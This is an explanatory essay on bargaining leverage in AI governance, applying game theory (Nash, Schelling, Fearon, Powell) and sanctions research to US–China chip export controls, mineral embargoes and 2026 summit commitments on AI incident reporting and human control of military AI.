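# Bargaining leverage and conditional commitments in AI governance

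## Conditional bargains over AI: the basic ideas and who depends on whom

Governments and companies bargain over artificial intelligence (AI) much as they bargain over arms or trade. One side wants to limit what the other builds or how the other uses it, and the other side wants chips, minerals, customers, contracts or relief from a threat. Each offers some of what it has on condition that the other delivers. The parties may be two states, a state and a company, or two competing companies. The limits range from a safety test before a product goes on sale to a halt in development.

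An episode from November 2026 has most of the elements of a conditional bargain over AI. On 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its rules on advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Three days later Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). What, if anything, did the two governments trade?

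The public record shows no concession made in exchange for the military promise. Bessent said the promise had nothing to do with the two countries' competition, and no written statement from the talks includes it, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out ("SI", short for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI). The promise was also partly old, since in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden had affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*.

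The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept supplying the United States with critical minerals. The chip rule strained that understanding, but China kept to its side. On 24 November its Commerce Ministry extended for two months the suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. The AI limit was not part of this visible trade, so it looks more like a statement both leaders found easy to make than a concession either obtained by giving something in return, though there may be private terms that would change this reading.

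### Leverage, threats and promises

A dispute between a tenant and her landlord illustrates the basic terms. The tenant's boiler breaks and the landlord does nothing about it. She can stop paying rent, which gives her leverage, the ability to make the other side worse off without a deal while suffering no more harm than one is willing to bear. If she would lose her home and had nowhere to go, the landlord would have little reason to believe her threat. Each party's fallback is what it gets if they make no deal or the deal collapses (another flat for her, an empty one for him), and a good fallback makes a party harder to pressure. The repair would be a concession, something of value that a party gives up in a bargain. If she offers to sign for two more years provided the boiler works by November, she has made a conditional commitment, a promise that binds only while a stated condition holds,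 usually that the other side does its part.

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the American economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence aims to prevent an act that has not begun, as when a tenant threatens to leave if the landlord raises the rent. Someone who makes such a threat can announce it and then wait, for years if necessary, and a target who does nothing can claim he never meant to act. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, means using a threat to make someone act or stop acting, as when a tenant withholds rent until the landlord fixes the boiler. She needs a deadline, because the landlord can otherwise delay indefinitely. She also usually has to start the pressure and keep it up, despite the burden on herself, until he visibly gives in. Schelling thought compellence was harder than deterrence for reasons like these.

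She also has to offer an assurance, which is the coercer's promise that the pressure will end and not resume if the target complies. If the landlord expects her to keep withholding rent over the windows after he fixes the boiler, he gains nothing by fixing it.

China's hold on minerals backed both compellent and deterrent threats in November 2026. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* carried a Commerce Ministry statement promising countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way". This was compellence, since the chip rule already existed. The ministry named neither a deadline nor a measure. A week later, in The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026), Zhao Minghao, a scholar of the United States at Fudan University, described a "re-escalation switch" that Beijing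 keeps in case the next American chip measure goes further. This is deterrence, which requires much less of Washington. China offered little assurance in either case. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, stressed in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) that China had extended the suspension of its export ban without dismantling its controls. Exporters still need licences, and sales to American military users remain illegal.

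A restriction gives a government leverage only if the government would lift it in return for something. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) sorts American views on selling AI technology abroad into three strategies: control, which keeps the technology among close allies; diffusion, which sells it widely so that foreign markets come to rely on it; and leverage, which uses exports to extract geopolitical and technological concessions. Winter-Levy drew on dozens of interviews with companies, officials and academics, and called the categories crude because the same person may want controls on chips but not on software. A government can't get concessions for chips it will never sell, and it has less to bargain with after it has sold them.

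A bargaining chip is a weapon, programme or restriction that its owner keeps or builds partly to trade it away. DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?* reported that Trump held back an arms package for Taiwan worth roughly $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip". It is less clear whether the November chip rule is also a bargaining chip. The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) observed that Trump often makes technology threats before meetings with Beijing, which would make the rule something to trade. The same report describes a Commerce Department under pressure after accounts of chip smuggling that it had failed to stop, which would make the rule simply a way to deny China chips. Chinese negotiators need to know which it is, because no concession would get the rule lifted if its purpose is denial.

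### What a party can concede

Most proposed limits apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, or to the states that host and use those models. Developers train a model by running it over large amounts of data to build its abilities. Training and running AI systems both require compute, which is processing power that comes mostly from specialised chips in data centres. The party receiving a concession cares a great deal about whether the giver can take it back and whether an outsider can see it.

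| Concession | Can the giver take it back? | Can an outsider see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing training, or capping the compute that goes into it | Yes, within days if the chips and staff are still in place. Time lost to a rival does not come back. | In part. Large data centres show up in satellite images and power use, but neither reveals whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers. |
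| Testing before release | Yes, when the next model comes. What the testers learned stays with them. | In part. A release is public. A developer's own use of a model before release is not. |
| Reporting incidents | Yes, by staying silent. A report already sent stays known. | Only the reports that arrive. |
| Limiting military use | Yes, by an order, possibly in the middle of a battle. | Hardly. The evidence sits in command records and software that armed forces keep secret. |
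| Admitting inspectors | Yes for future visits, no for what inspectors have already seen. | Yes. The side that sent the inspectors notices at once if the host turns them away. |

Pausing or capping AI development is the concession the US government has refused most openly. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026) interpreted the post as a refusal to negotiate limits on development. Two days later he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", citing a lead over China of at least a year, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported. A leader who doubts that the rival would stop has a clear reason to refuse. Export controls, which require a government licence to sell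 or transfer listed goods or technology abroad, are meant to achieve part of the same result without the rival's consent. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, described their goal as slowing China's ability to develop AI.

Incident reporting has gone further, at least on paper. At the September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House did not say when it would open, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using it and what information each side would share. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had expected such a hotline, told the Los Angeles Times that its usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how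 much priority each government gave it.

The Shenzhen understanding on military use is even vaguer. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance or decided which operations count as major. The missing definitions matter even if both sides are sincere. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay in human hands, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The promise would then achieve very little, even though a person would still give the final approval.

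Inspection rights are agreed rights to enter sites, see records or test systems in order to check compliance. They differ from the other concessions in the table because they make those concessions easier to observe. They are one part of verification, which covers all the means of checking compliance, including intelligence and technical monitoring. They also have a drawback that the other concessions mostly lack, since an inspector who can confirm a cap on training may learn how the training works. In September, CBS News reported, Trump said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". He was talking about sharing technology with China in general, but the objection applies just as strongly to inspectors.

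By the end of November 2026, Washington and Beijing had publicly agreed to a reporting channel and to human control of major military operations, the two commitments in the table that are hardest for a rival to observe. Trump had also announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but KJZZ could find no further details (*Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). Governments may first concede what they can most easily withdraw. It may also be that neither government wants a software error to start a war, in which case they needed no leverage to agree. Both explanations could be true, and three months of summits are too little evidence to distinguish between them.

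### Who depends on whom

Making an advanced AI chip depends on companies in several countries. American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the processors, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes most of the advanced ones. Its factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the finest patterns. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle each withhold their part, but the US government has taken much of this power for itself, because its export controls also apply to foreign factories that rely on American tools or software.

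Sources disagree about how badly China needs this chain. At the end of 2024, Winter-Levy judged that China could not make enough leading-edge chips for its own purposes, but warned that the American position would not last forever. Two years later, Triolo told Pak that Chinese developers still preferred Nvidia's chips and that Chinese chipmakers could not keep up with demand, though this might begin to change in 2027. Bessent, however, told CNBC that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip and the best they may buy under licence, which he attributed to China's effort to build its own chips. Both accounts can be true if China depends on the very best chips, which Chinese companies could rent until November. In that case, permission to buy the H200 is a weak inducement.

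China's reliance on computing capacity rented abroad is one of the tightest dependencies for which an estimate exists. Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7 per cent, according to The Business Times. A supplier that rents out chips also keeps leverage that a seller loses, because it can end the service. The November rule gives Washington similar leverage. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a foreign data centre may need American authorisation even for chips it has already installed, if it starts renting enough of their capacity to Chinese companies. Washington's leverage depends on American officials enforcing the rule, and their record on smuggling gives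 some reason to doubt that they will.

Dependence in the other direction is most extreme in minerals. China accounts for 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80 per cent of its natural graphite and 36 per cent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates for 2025 cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Manufacturers use gallium, germanium and antimony in products from semiconductors to satellites and military equipment. China's share of gallium is a greater threat to buyers than its share of antimony, because buyers who lose access to Chinese gallium have almost nowhere to turn until someone builds new capacity, whereas antimony buyers can look to the mines elsewhere that produce 64 per cent of the supply. The Straits Times credits China's mineral controls with helping to make Washington back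 down in the 2025 trade war.

Using either kind of leverage tends to weaken it. Haishi Li, an economist at Hong Kong University, told Pak that the American controls leave the whole Chinese market to Chinese chipmakers, and Trump similarly said that the Chinese would make the chips themselves if Americans did not sell them. Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong told The Business Times that China aims to end its reliance on American technology in two to three years. American officials have likewise urged other large economies to find mineral suppliers outside China. Both governments therefore have a reason to use their leverage while it lasts, but also a reason to hold back to avoid speeding up the other side's search for alternatives.

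Third countries depend on the same chain and have things to offer in return. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want American chips, and they can supply the capital and energy that American companies need for new data centres. Winter-Levy noted that such deals carry a risk for the United States, because once the data centre stands on foreign soil, the host government could seize it, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. The chip supplier has most of the leverage until the data centre is built, when a good deal of it passes to the host.

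Companies face two further kinds of pressure. A government that buys AI systems can cancel the contract. This does little harm if the contract is a small part of the developer's sales, but much more if the government can also stop other firms from dealing with the developer. The developer can also put pressure on the government when officials have come to rely on its product. Governments can use access to a large consumer market in a similar way. The European Union sets conditions on AI products sold to its residents, and the United States uses tariffs to put a price on access to American buyers. VOA reported that in late November 2026, with the truce still in force, Washington announced plans for a 20 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

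Such figures measure how badly one side could hurt another, but not how much it could obtain by holding back. In November, China threatened countermeasures while the chip rule stayed in place. Even if one side uses its leverage to secure a promise to limit AI, that promise may not outlast the pressure, because both sides are working to need each other less. Each side would also need a way to check that the other was keeping the promise. Customs officers can weigh a shipment of gallium, but nobody outside a command post can yet tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

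## How leverage shifts the terms of a deal

Two states that would both gain from a deal still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Each will accept only terms that beat its fallback, so a state that can worsen the other's fallback can usually get better terms. The size of the improvement depends on how much carrying out the threat would hurt each state.

### Splitting the surplus

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked how two people would divide a gain that neither can have without the other. He assumed that both are highly rational, that they bargain equally well and that each knows exactly what the other wants. He then listed conditions that a reasonable division should meet. For example, the two should not settle for one division if another would leave both better off, and they should get the same if their positions are identical. The only division that meets all his conditions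 is the one that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. When the two can pay each other in money, each side gets its fallback (what it would have without a deal) plus half the surplus, which is the deal's value beyond the two fallbacks combined.

Suppose states A and B could agree to limit their AI development, and the agreement would be worth $100 billion a year to them jointly. Without it, A would still have $50 billion and B would have $20 billion. If they split the $30 billion surplus equally, A gets $65 billion and B gets $35 billion. A might collect its larger share as a payment, cheaper minerals or looser limits on itself. A gets more than B only because it would have more without a deal.

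*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends Nash's 1950 bargaining theory, in which the two sides could not hurt each other, to include threats. Each side first chooses what it will do if there is no deal. Suppose A threatens a chip embargo that would cost B 10 a year and A itself 4 in lost sales. The fallbacks drop from 50 and 20 to 46 and 10, the surplus grows from 30 to 44, and the split moves from 65 and 35 to 68 and 32. A gains 3 without imposing the embargo. If B then threatens to withhold minerals, which would cost A 8 and B 2, the split returns to 65 and 35.

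| Illustrative case | A's fallback | B's fallback | Surplus | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threats | 50 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 35 |
| A threatens a chip embargo | 46 | 10 | 44 | 68 | 32 |
| B also threatens a minerals embargo | 38 | 8 | 54 | 65 | 35 |
| No threats, but A values its lead at 85 | 85 | 20 | −5 | No deal | No deal |

The reason is easier to see in a formula from *Counter-terrorism analysis using cooperative game theory* (2021), which in the terms of this example reads:

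A's share = ½ × (value of the deal + A's fallback − B's fallback)

A threat therefore improves the threatener's terms by half the difference between the harm it would do to the other side and the harm it would do to the threatener. A's embargo would harm B by 10 and A by 4, so threatening it gains A 3. B's embargo would harm A by 8 and B by 2, so B's threat takes those 3 back. A threat that would hurt both sides equally doesn't change the terms, and one that would hurt the threatener more makes the threatener's terms worse.

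B's counter-leverage cancels A's gain, so the two states are bargaining over the same terms as before, but the threats make failed talks worse for them. Without the threats, the two states would have 70 a year between them if talks failed. With both embargoes in force, they would have 46, so a misjudgement that ended the talks would lose them an extra 24 a year.

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that a party can even end up worse off than if it had never bargained. Suppose A's embargo would lower B's payoff by 40 instead of 10, and B had no counter-threat. A would then get 83 and B 17. B would accept this deal to avoid the embargo, even though it had 20 before the threat.

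In some cases no deal can satisfy both sides. Suppose A is ahead in AI and values that lead so highly that its fallback is worth 85 a year. A won't accept less than 85 and B won't accept less than 20, so together they need 105 from a deal worth 100. In September 2026, Trump refused to slow American AI development, citing the country's lead over China. This may have been such a case, but it may also have been an opening position, and an outsider can't easily tell which.

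Leverage can create a deal where none existed. If B makes its minerals threat while A values its lead at 85, A's fallback drops to 77 and B's to 18. These add up to 95, so a deal worth 100 is possible again, and A would accept 79.5. A would be worse off than if B had no minerals to withhold, but better off than under the embargo. This depends on A believing the threat.

### Why bargains fail when both sides could gain

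Real governments do not know each other's fallbacks. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, made this one of his main explanations of why states fight even though fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. He imagined two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both should prefer any split that gives each at least $31. More generally, if A would win with probability *p*, and war would cost A and B shares *a* and *b* of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range widens as the cost of war to either side rises.

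The range disappears if each side is certain it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete, because two rational governments could compare what they know and agree on the odds. He argued that they don't because each has private information about its strength or determination and a reason to misrepresent it.

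Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russia's leaders were almost sure they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Russia might have made concessions if it had known this too, but it would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its own army.

Embargo threats can fail in the same way. Suppose B has quietly found other chip suppliers, so that A's embargo would cost B only 4 a year, while A still believes it would cost 10. A demands 68. B knows that the embargo would hurt both sides equally and holds out for 35. Their demands add up to 103, and the talks fail even though the true surplus is 38. B could tell A that the embargo would hardly hurt, but it would say the same if the embargo were ruinous. The conflicting accounts of how badly Chinese developers need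 American chips may partly reflect this problem, since officials on both sides have reasons to slant their public statements.

Fearon showed that when a state loses nothing by making an announcement, the other side will generally make the same demand whatever it hears. He also showed that a state unsure of its rival's resolve will often do best to demand somewhat more than is safe, accepting some risk of war in return for better terms if the rival gives in. Talks can therefore collapse even when both sides act rationally. *War Is in the Error Term* goes further, arguing that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular dispute ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If this also holds for embargoes, a government can use theory to judge which threats are riskier but not to predict which one will fail.

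(Fearon's other main explanation is that one side may expect the other to break the deal later, a problem that belongs with the question of why promises last.)

### Making a threat believable

A threat is easy to believe if the threatener would want to carry it out anyway. With most embargo threats, the target may reasonably doubt that the embargo will come, because once the target has refused, an embargo only adds to the threatener's losses. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the answer is to give up one's own freedom to back down. He described a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale. This works only if the seller can see the bet and the buyer can't get out of it.

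A government can show determination by accepting a burden that a less determined government would refuse. Schelling mentioned negotiators whose legislature has fixed their position by law and will not meet again in time to change it, and leaders who stir up public opinion so that any retreat would humiliate them. Fearon's list includes building weapons, mobilising troops and signing alliances. A chip rule that already costs domestic companies sales is better evidence of determination than the Chinese Commerce Ministry's warning of countermeasures, which the ministry could issue without giving anything up.

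Schelling and Nash disagree about which threats can work. In Nash's model, a threat that would hurt the threatener more than the target backfires. Schelling pointed out that a driver can threaten to smash an old car with a new one, and the owner of the old car will give way if he believes the threat. In the illustrative example, if A could irrevocably bind itself to the embargo unless it gets 80, B would accept the remaining 20 because its fallback is only 10. The two accounts differ because Schelling's driver commits first and leaves the other to respond, whereas Nash gave both sides the same opportunity to commit. If both bind themselves to incompatible demands, neither gets anything. Nash's split is probably the better guide when two large powers can each retaliate, and Schelling's reasoning when only one party can bind itself.

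The agenda also affects the terms of a deal. Schelling gave the example of two projects that each cost 3 and are each worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. The first party would not pay for either project alone, so the second pays for both. But if the second can credibly refuse to do one unless the first does the other, the first will pay 3 for one project to get benefits worth 4 from the two. Linking issues can also make threats easier to use, because negotiators with authority to discuss only cheese and car tariffs are hard to pressure with a threat about some other tariff. A government that fears for its mineral supply therefore has a reason to keep talks on AI limits separate from talks on minerals, while its rival has a reason to combine them.

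### How leverage wears out

The harm an embargo does usually changes over time. Suppose that B builds its own chip factories and the annual cost of A's embargo to B falls from 10 to 4, while A's lost sales stay at 4. The threat of an embargo then no longer gets A the extra 3 it used to. If the cost to B falls to 2, the threat moves the split to 64 and 36, and A would do better to drop it.

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student's prize essay, sets out three conditions for economic leverage, taken from William Norris of Texas A&M University. The state applying pressure must need the trade less than the target does, and the target must be unable to buy the same thing elsewhere at a similar price. The demand must be small enough for the target to grant, because no amount of economic pain will make a state give up something it considers vital to its survival. These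 conditions fit the arithmetic above well. Unequal need is the difference in harm, the lack of substitutes keeps that difference from shrinking, and an excessive demand is the case where A values its lead at 85.

According to the essay, American pressure on China over the past decade met none of the three. China's share of direct US imports fell by eight percentage points between 2017 and 2024, but total imports kept rising as firms bought from Vietnam, Mexico and Taiwan. Japanese multinationals in China reacted similarly. Between 2012 and 2022, 81 per cent took at least one step to reduce their risk, but only about a fifth decoupled, and 43 per cent expanded elsewhere while keeping their Chinese operations. Firms can evidently prepare to do without a partner long before they stop trading with it, so a government that judges its leverage by current sales may overestimate it.

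In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) expected economic pressure to disappoint, partly because a modern state can usually limit the damage by finding other goods and suppliers. He argued that rulers can shift the rest onto their opponents or people without political power, and that nationalism makes whole societies willing to suffer rather than give in to foreigners. If he is right, a simple calculation of lost income overstates the pressure on the people who decide.

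### The record of sanctions and threats

The best-known count of economic sanctions is in *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007). Its 174 case studies run from the blockade of Germany in the First World War to 2000 and yield 204 observations, since some cases involve several goals or targets. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. By this standard, sanctions succeeded in 70 of the 204 observations, or 34 per cent. This threshold is fairly low, because a 9 requires only a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal.

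The rates vary a good deal with the demand and with how friendly the two countries were beforehand:

| Goal of the sanctions | All cases | Cordial relations | Neutral relations | Antagonistic relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 51% | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 31% | 46% | 22% | 15% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 21% | 20% | 33% | 0% |
| Weakening military potential | 31% | 50% | 10% | 40% |
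| Other major policy change | 30% | 56% | 29% | 0% |
| All goals | 34% | 46% | 33% | 19% |

Some of these cells contain few cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Still, seven of the nine successes against antagonistic targets also involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions on autocracies succeeded in 28 per cent of cases, against 47 per cent for democracies. These figures are discouraging for a government that hopes to obtain AI limits from a hostile great power through economic pressure alone. A small demand, such as a reporting channel, is more likely to succeed than a demand to halt development, though even modest demands seldom succeeded against adversaries.

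Pape thought the overall figure was far too generous. He re-examined an earlier edition of the dataset, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He counted a case as a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand, the threat or use of sanctions came before the concession, and no other explanation was more credible. He concluded that force had decided 18 of the 40, the target had made no meaningful concession in eight, six were trade disputes, and three were impossible to judge. This left five successes, or about 4 per cent of the 115 cases. In one of the rejected cases, Greece in 1925, the League of Nations had turned down economic sanctions and sent ships instead.

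Much of the gap between the 34 and 4 per cent success rates comes from cases that involved both sanctions and force, in which Hufbauer and colleagues give sanctions partial credit and Pape usually gives them none. Pape's rule is more useful for a bargain in which nobody is prepared to go to war. But his definition leaves out trade disputes, in which he accepted that economic pressure can work, and an exchange of chips for minerals looks much more like a trade dispute than like most of his cases. He also argued that an embargo meant only to hold back a rival's military technology is not coercion, because the rival can't end it by conceding. Neither success rate is relevant to chip controls of that kind.

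The dataset's compilers have described a bias in the other direction. In Cato Unbound, an online journal, they wrote that some governments impose sanctions to satisfy angry voters and hardly expect the target to change. Their example was Ronald Reagan's measures after Soviet fighters shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. They do not count a satisfied public as a success, so such cases lower the success rate. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) later summarised the academic literature and put success at about 40 per cent for conventional trade and financial sanctions and about 20 per cent for most targeted ones, including those aimed at a single sector. Chip controls are closer to targeted sanctions.

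Military threats have a mixed record too. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (2011), the political scientist Todd Sechser collected 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change course and threatened force if it refused. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), he and Matthew Fuhrmann used these cases to test whether nuclear weapons make such threats more successful. Nuclear states succeeded in about a fifth of their attempts and other states in about a third. After allowing for other differences, they found no nuclear advantage. They argued that a nuclear strike is a poor way to seize what is in dispute and would harm the attacker too much for the threat to be believable. Threatening greater harm therefore adds little leverage if the target doubts that the threatener would accept the consequences of inflicting it.

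### Threats that nobody had to carry out

These success rates share a weakness in that their cases are not a random sample of threats. Schelling noted that a threatener need not carry out a threat that succeeds. Suppose governments threaten 100 countries with sanctions and 60 give in at once. The governments impose sanctions on the other 40, of which 10 eventually concede. A researcher who studies only imposed sanctions will find a success rate of 25 per cent, although 70 of the 100 threats worked. The Hufbauer dataset includes some cases that never went beyond a threat, such as American pressure on Ecuador after a coup in 2000, and Sechser's was designed to cover threats, but neither can include a private warning that left no record.

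Daniel Drezner described a related distortion in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999). Governments are quickest to sanction adversaries, with whom they expect further conflict. Adversaries concede little because they expect that conflict too and fear that giving way now will weaken them next time. Allies would concede more, but governments are reluctant to sanction them. The success rates of 46 per cent against friendly targets and 19 per cent against hostile ones fit his argument. If he is right, the average success rate is low partly because of which targets governments choose.

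Nicholas Miller found a similar pattern in nuclear policy. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), he studied what happened after American legislation in the late 1970s made sanctions a credible response to nuclear weapons programmes. Sanctions failed to stop programmes already under way, but Miller argued that the prospect of sanctions deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting one. The countries that went ahead were mostly isolated regimes with little to lose, and their programmes are the ones recorded as failures of sanctions. This is evidence about deterrence, so it does not show that threats can end an existing programme.

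Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are, because governments often don't make threats they expect to fail. The two effects bias the evidence in opposite directions, and nobody knows their relative size for AI. If a government dropped plans for a large AI programme because it feared losing its chip supply, researchers would probably never hear of it, and would have trouble telling that government from one that never wanted the programme.

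## Why promises made under pressure are kept or broken

Either side may break a deal after signing it. Suppose states A and B from the earlier example agree to limit their AI development. B may accept A's concessions and secretly keep training larger models. A may accept B's limits and then keep up the pressure or make new demands. If both foresee that one of them will later gain by breaking the deal, they may never sign it, even though both would be better off with it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

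Cheating by B and continued pressure by A need separate treatment, because a clause that discourages B from cheating can make it easier for A to keep punishing B.

### When cheating pays

B compares what it would get over many years by complying with what it would get by cheating. If it complies, it gets *c* every year. If it cheats, it gets a larger amount *d* for one year, then A finds out and ends the deal for good, leaving B with only its fallback *n* each year. The comparison depends on *w*, the weight B gives to a benefit next year relative to the same benefit now. With a *w* of 0.5, a gain of 10 next year is worth 5 today. Leaders who expect to lose office soon, or who think the deal will soon stop mattering, have a low *w*.

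Complying is worth *c* + *wc* + *w*²*c* and so on, which adds up to *c*/(1 − *w*). Cheating is worth *d* in the first year and *wn*/(1 − *w*) afterwards. B therefore keeps the deal if

*c*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *d* + *wn*/(1 − *w*)

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (*d* − *c*)/(*d* − *n*)

Suppose that B gets 35 a year by complying and 50 in the year it cheats. The lowest weight at which B keeps the deal then depends on what happens after A catches it:

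| After A catches B | B's fallback (*n*) | Lowest weight at which B complies |
|---|---|---|
| The deal ends | 20 | 0.50 |
| The deal ends and both states impose their embargoes | 8 | 0.36 |
| The deal ends, but B keeps a lasting lead from its year of cheating | 30 | 0.75 |

The embargoes make the deal safer because B has more to lose by cheating. This only works if B expects A to impose its embargo after discovering the breach, even though doing so would hurt A too. A lasting lead makes the deal much less safe. If the lead were worth 35 a year or more, B would cheat however much it cared about the future.

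Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, derived an equivalent condition that includes the time a state takes to notice cheating and respond. If A needed two years instead of one, the lowest weight in the table's first case would rise from 0.5 to about 0.71. He also found that lopsided deals between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms has more reason to break them. In the earlier example, A's threat of a chip embargo pushed B's share down to 32. As long as the embargo would still hurt B, B complies at any weight above 0.45. If B later finds other chip suppliers and its fallback recovers to 20, the threshold rises to 0.6. A has won better terms, but B's compliance now depends on A keeping its leverage.

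### When power shifts quickly

The formula assumes that each side's fallback stays the same from year to year. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) studies what happens when one side is growing stronger. The rising state would like to promise that it won't use its future strength to demand more. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, the promise fails because both states know it will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore attack while it still has the advantage.

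Powell showed that bargaining breaks down if the rising state's fallback grows in a single period by more than the surplus from a deal. In the earlier example, the deal was worth 100 a year and the surplus was 30. Suppose A could secure its fallback of 50 a year permanently by racing ahead now, and B expects a breakthrough that will raise its own fallback from 20 to 60 from next year. B will then never accept less than 60, so A can expect at most 40 a year. Even if B offers A the entire 100 this year, A does better by racing, unless it values next year's payoffs at less than about 0.83 times this year's. If the breakthrough raised B's fallback only to 40, A could still get up to 60 a year and a deal would be possible.

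The same condition applies to war. If fighting would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a patient state prefers to fight when its rival's chance of winning is about to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

Fast AI progress makes this problem harder. When a technology improves slowly, two governments have time to adjust their terms before either becomes much more powerful than it was at signing. If each new generation of models greatly changes what a state can do, the shift in power may exceed anything the other side could offer as compensation. American officials who think their country's lead over China is temporary have the same reason to press on as any declining state. Nobody has reliably estimated the shift or the surplus for AI, so Powell's condition identifies the danger but doesn't show that a deal is impossible.

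Better information would not necessarily prevent war. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. By 1939 they had become more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede, which made war more likely.

Patience also has mixed effects. It makes B more likely to comply in the simple formula, but the political scientist Tingley found the opposite when bargaining strength is about to shift. A state that values the future more has more to lose if its rival grows stronger, so it is more tempted to act early.

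Fearon found that the prospect of a long-lasting deal can also delay agreement. In his model, two states choose between a deal that favours one and a deal that favours the other, and each holds out hoping the other will give in. Better terms are worth more if the deal will last for decades, so both have more reason to wait. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20 per cent more than the worse one and leaders discount future benefits by 10 per cent a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they reach agreement within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With a 5 per cent discount rate, that falls to about 39 per cent. Fearon acknowledged that allowing only two deals makes the model restrictive. The theoretical prediction is unclear when states can offer compromises in between.

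He also predicted that governments that expected a deal to be unenforceable might discuss how to monitor it, sign something vague for political reasons, or not negotiate at all. The Shenzhen promise on military AI looks like one of these vague agreements. His prediction may also explain why studies of real negotiations report surprisingly little worry about cheating, since governments would seldom negotiate seriously where they expected it.

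### When the pressure may not stop

A coercer needs the target to believe both its threat and its assurance that it will hold back if the target complies. This is difficult because steps that make the threat more believable tend to make the assurance less believable, a problem Pauly (2024) calls the assurance dilemma in *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't*. For example, a state that can keep up an embargo at little cost to itself can easily continue it after the target complies.

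Let *r* be what B gets by resisting, *s* what it gets if it concedes and A lifts the pressure, and *p* what it gets if it concedes and A doesn't. If *q* is the chance of real relief, B concedes when *qs* + (1 − *q*)*p* is at least *r*, or

*q* ≥ (*r* − *p*)/(*s* − *p*)

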